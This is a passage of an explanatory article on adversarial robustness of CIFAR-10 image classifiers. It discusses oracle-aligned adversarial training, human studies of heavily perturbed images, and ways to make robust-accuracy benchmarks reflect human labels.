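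| PGD, budget of 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| PGD, budget of 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| TRADES, budget of 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES, budget of 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |

PGD training gained 11 points at 16/255 but lost 16 points on unaltered pictures. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop to the conflicting labels. Those labels can't easily explain the TRADES results, because training at 16/255 lowered the network's accuracy even at 16/255, where the test uses the same original labels as the training. Some of the drop probably comes from the difficulty of the training. Addepalli and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the loss stops improving very early when the perturbations are large.

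Their own method first divides each ball into two sets. The Oracle-Invariant set contains the pictures that people still give the original label, and the Oracle-Sensitive set contains those whose label has changed. Ideally, a network would keep its answer on the first set and switch to people's new answer on the second. They would place no requirement on pictures that people can't label.

Since nobody can label every attacked picture during training, the method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, relies on stand-ins:

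1. While the budget is below 12/255, it treats every change as harmless and trains in the ordinary way.
2. As the budget rises from 12/255 to 16/255, it alternates between two kinds of training step.
3. In one kind, the attack pays a penalty for increasing the LPIPS distance, which should keep the class the same. The network learns to give the same output as for the original.
4. In the other kind, the attack has no such penalty and may add features of another class. The network's target is then a blend of its output for the original and its output for a version attacked with a budget at least as large.

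Suppose the network gives the original image a 90% probability of frog and 10% of deer, and gives the strongly attacked version 30% and 70%. If the original's prediction has a weight of three-quarters in the blend, the target is 75% frog and 25% deer. Training still pushes the network towards "frog", but no longer penalizes it for giving some probability to deer.

With a large network, the method scored 58.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 26.57% at 16/255. The best earlier method that used no extra training data scored 56.17% and 23.11%. Both methods were about 85% accurate on unaltered images.

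An experiment with a smaller network shows why a higher score at 16/255 isn't always better. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both the LPIPS penalty and the blended target, accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 16/255 rose from 22.73% to 24.93%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 80.24% to 77.16%. The gain at 16/255 is measured against the original labels, but some of the pictures behind it may no longer match those labels, such as a frog that people would now call a deer. If so, the network has learned to classify those pictures incorrectly.

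Only people could settle whether a perturbed image still belongs to its class, and Addepalli and colleagues didn't run a study with viewers. They judged examples by eye and used the network's own predictions in place of human labels. They also describe changes of 8/255 as imperceptible on CIFAR-10 and train as if changes of up to 12/255 preserved the class, although Bartoldson and colleagues later found images whose labels had changed at 8/255. For their main test at 16/255, they used two attacks that don't follow the network's gradient, expecting these not to change an image's class. That is plausible, because following a robust network's gradient tends to move an image towards another class.

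Addepalli and colleagues report that LPIPS could separate the pictures that seemed to have changed class from those that hadn't when it used an adversarially trained network, but not when it used an ordinary AlexNet. If people's labels confirmed this, this version of LPIPS would be useful for screening attacked pictures.

### Pictures that only the classifier can read

A classifier can also give a picture the same label after people can no longer see anything in it. In July 2026, Borji tested such cases in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. The attack reverses PGD by lowering the loss for the original label at each step and pushing the picture back out whenever it comes within a set L2 distance of the original.

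Five people looked at CIFAR-10 pictures altered in this way and chose one of the ten classes or "cannot tell". Nobody saw the same photograph at two strengths. For comparison, the participants also saw pictures with random noise of the same L2 length.

| L2 setting | Answers | Correct | "Cannot tell" | Correct with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 40 | 85% | 7% | 85% |
| 1 | 16 | 88% | 6% | 73% |
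| 2.5 | 17 | 88% | 0% | 81% |
| 5 | 19 | 63% | 11% | 50% |
| 8 | 19 | 37% | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 23 | 9% | 78% | 8% |
| 16 | 12 | 8% | 83% | 5% |

The classifier was right on all the attacked pictures, partly because Borji used only those on which it had kept the original label. But the attack rarely failed, so this excluded few pictures.

At the largest distances, most people couldn't name anything in the pictures. The attack had ruined these pictures but turned few of them into pictures of something else. The classifier gets full credit for them under the original-label definition, while under the human-label definition they have no right answer. People named other classes mostly at distances of 5 and 8, where about five of the 19 answers were a wrong class. That is too few to estimate how often the attack changes a picture's class.

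People did about as badly with random noise as with the attack, with no statistically reliable difference. The human results therefore show that people fail when perturbations are this large, but not that the attack is especially good at hiding objects from them. They also give no evidence that people fail within the usual budget of 8/255. Perturbations within that budget have an L2 length of at most 1.74, and people did as well at 2.5 as on the unaltered photographs.

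The classifier's certainty is still a fault, because a good system would decline to answer. Borji tried two detectors based on the network's confidence, and neither flagged any of the pictures. A third, which measures how unusual the network's internal activity is, flagged them all. When he adapted the attack to account for that detector, the detection rate fell to zero and the attack still succeeded almost every time. Robust accuracy doesn't measure this vulnerability, since a network with 45% robust accuracy was just as vulnerable as an undefended one.

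### What it would cost to repair the score

Setting a separate budget for each image would keep every ball smaller than the distance at which that image changes class. Addepalli and colleagues suggest contrast as a guide. Suppose a dog is 20 brightness levels lighter than the wall behind it. Darkening the dog and lightening the wall by 8 levels each reduces the difference to 4, and the dog almost disappears. If the dog is 200 levels lighter, the same change leaves a difference of 184. In their CIFAR-10 and SVHN examples, large perturbations changed what low-contrast images seemed to show but left high-contrast ones recognisable.

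Contrast takes very little computation, and attacks and proofs work with any radius. But it is only a hypothesis that contrast predicts where the class changes, and Addepalli and colleagues support it with examples they inspected themselves. To set the scale, someone would have to measure how far a sample of pictures can be perturbed before their class changes. Scores would also no longer be comparable with those from the past decade.

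Removing invalid images, as Bartoldson and colleagues propose, keeps the usual perturbation budget but requires people to look at the attacked images. For one network, their three raters each judged two versions of 2,629 images, for a total of 15,774 judgements. Each network needs its own list of invalid images. All 98 defended networks on RobustBench fail on at least 2,629 images, so covering the whole leaderboard this way would take more than 1.5 million judgements. Removal also discards the images on which the network gave the same new label as people did, although the human-label definition would count those answers as correct.

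Borji proposes plotting accuracy against perturbation size, for people as well as for networks. Plotting the network's curve takes only more computation. For the large network that Addepalli and colleagues trained, the curve would pass through 85.3% with no perturbation, 58.0% at 8/255 and 26.6% at 16/255. A curve also reveals some faulty tests. A larger ball contains every picture in a smaller one, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the allowed perturbation grows. Gilmer and colleagues call an apparent rise "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign that the attack has failed.

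The human curve is harder to obtain, but without it a reader can't tell at what budget the network's curve stops measuring mistakes. The human curve also depends on which perturbations people see, and one based on random noise would make too large a budget look safe. If two networks' curves cross, neither network is more robust at every budget.

Of these repairs, only asking people to relabel the attacked pictures measures the human-label error directly, but it also takes the most work. People would have to label pictures during the attack as well as at the end, because the search depends on which candidates they would still put in the original class. A 40-step attack on 10,000 test images produces 400,000 pictures, and each would need labels from several people. Even then, the result would be only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

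Reusing a fixed set of altered images that people have relabelled would cost much less than collecting new labels for each classifier. Tramèr and colleagues tested every classifier on the same altered digits, partly because human labels are expensive. A benchmark could report robust accuracy in a small ball alongside how often the classifier agrees with the human labels on such a set. A network that raised its robust accuracy by ignoring real changes of class would then score lower on agreement.

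Developers could train on a fixed set once it was public, so the benchmark would need new pictures from time to time. For CIFAR-10, someone would first have to search the 8/255 balls for changes that alter people's answers.
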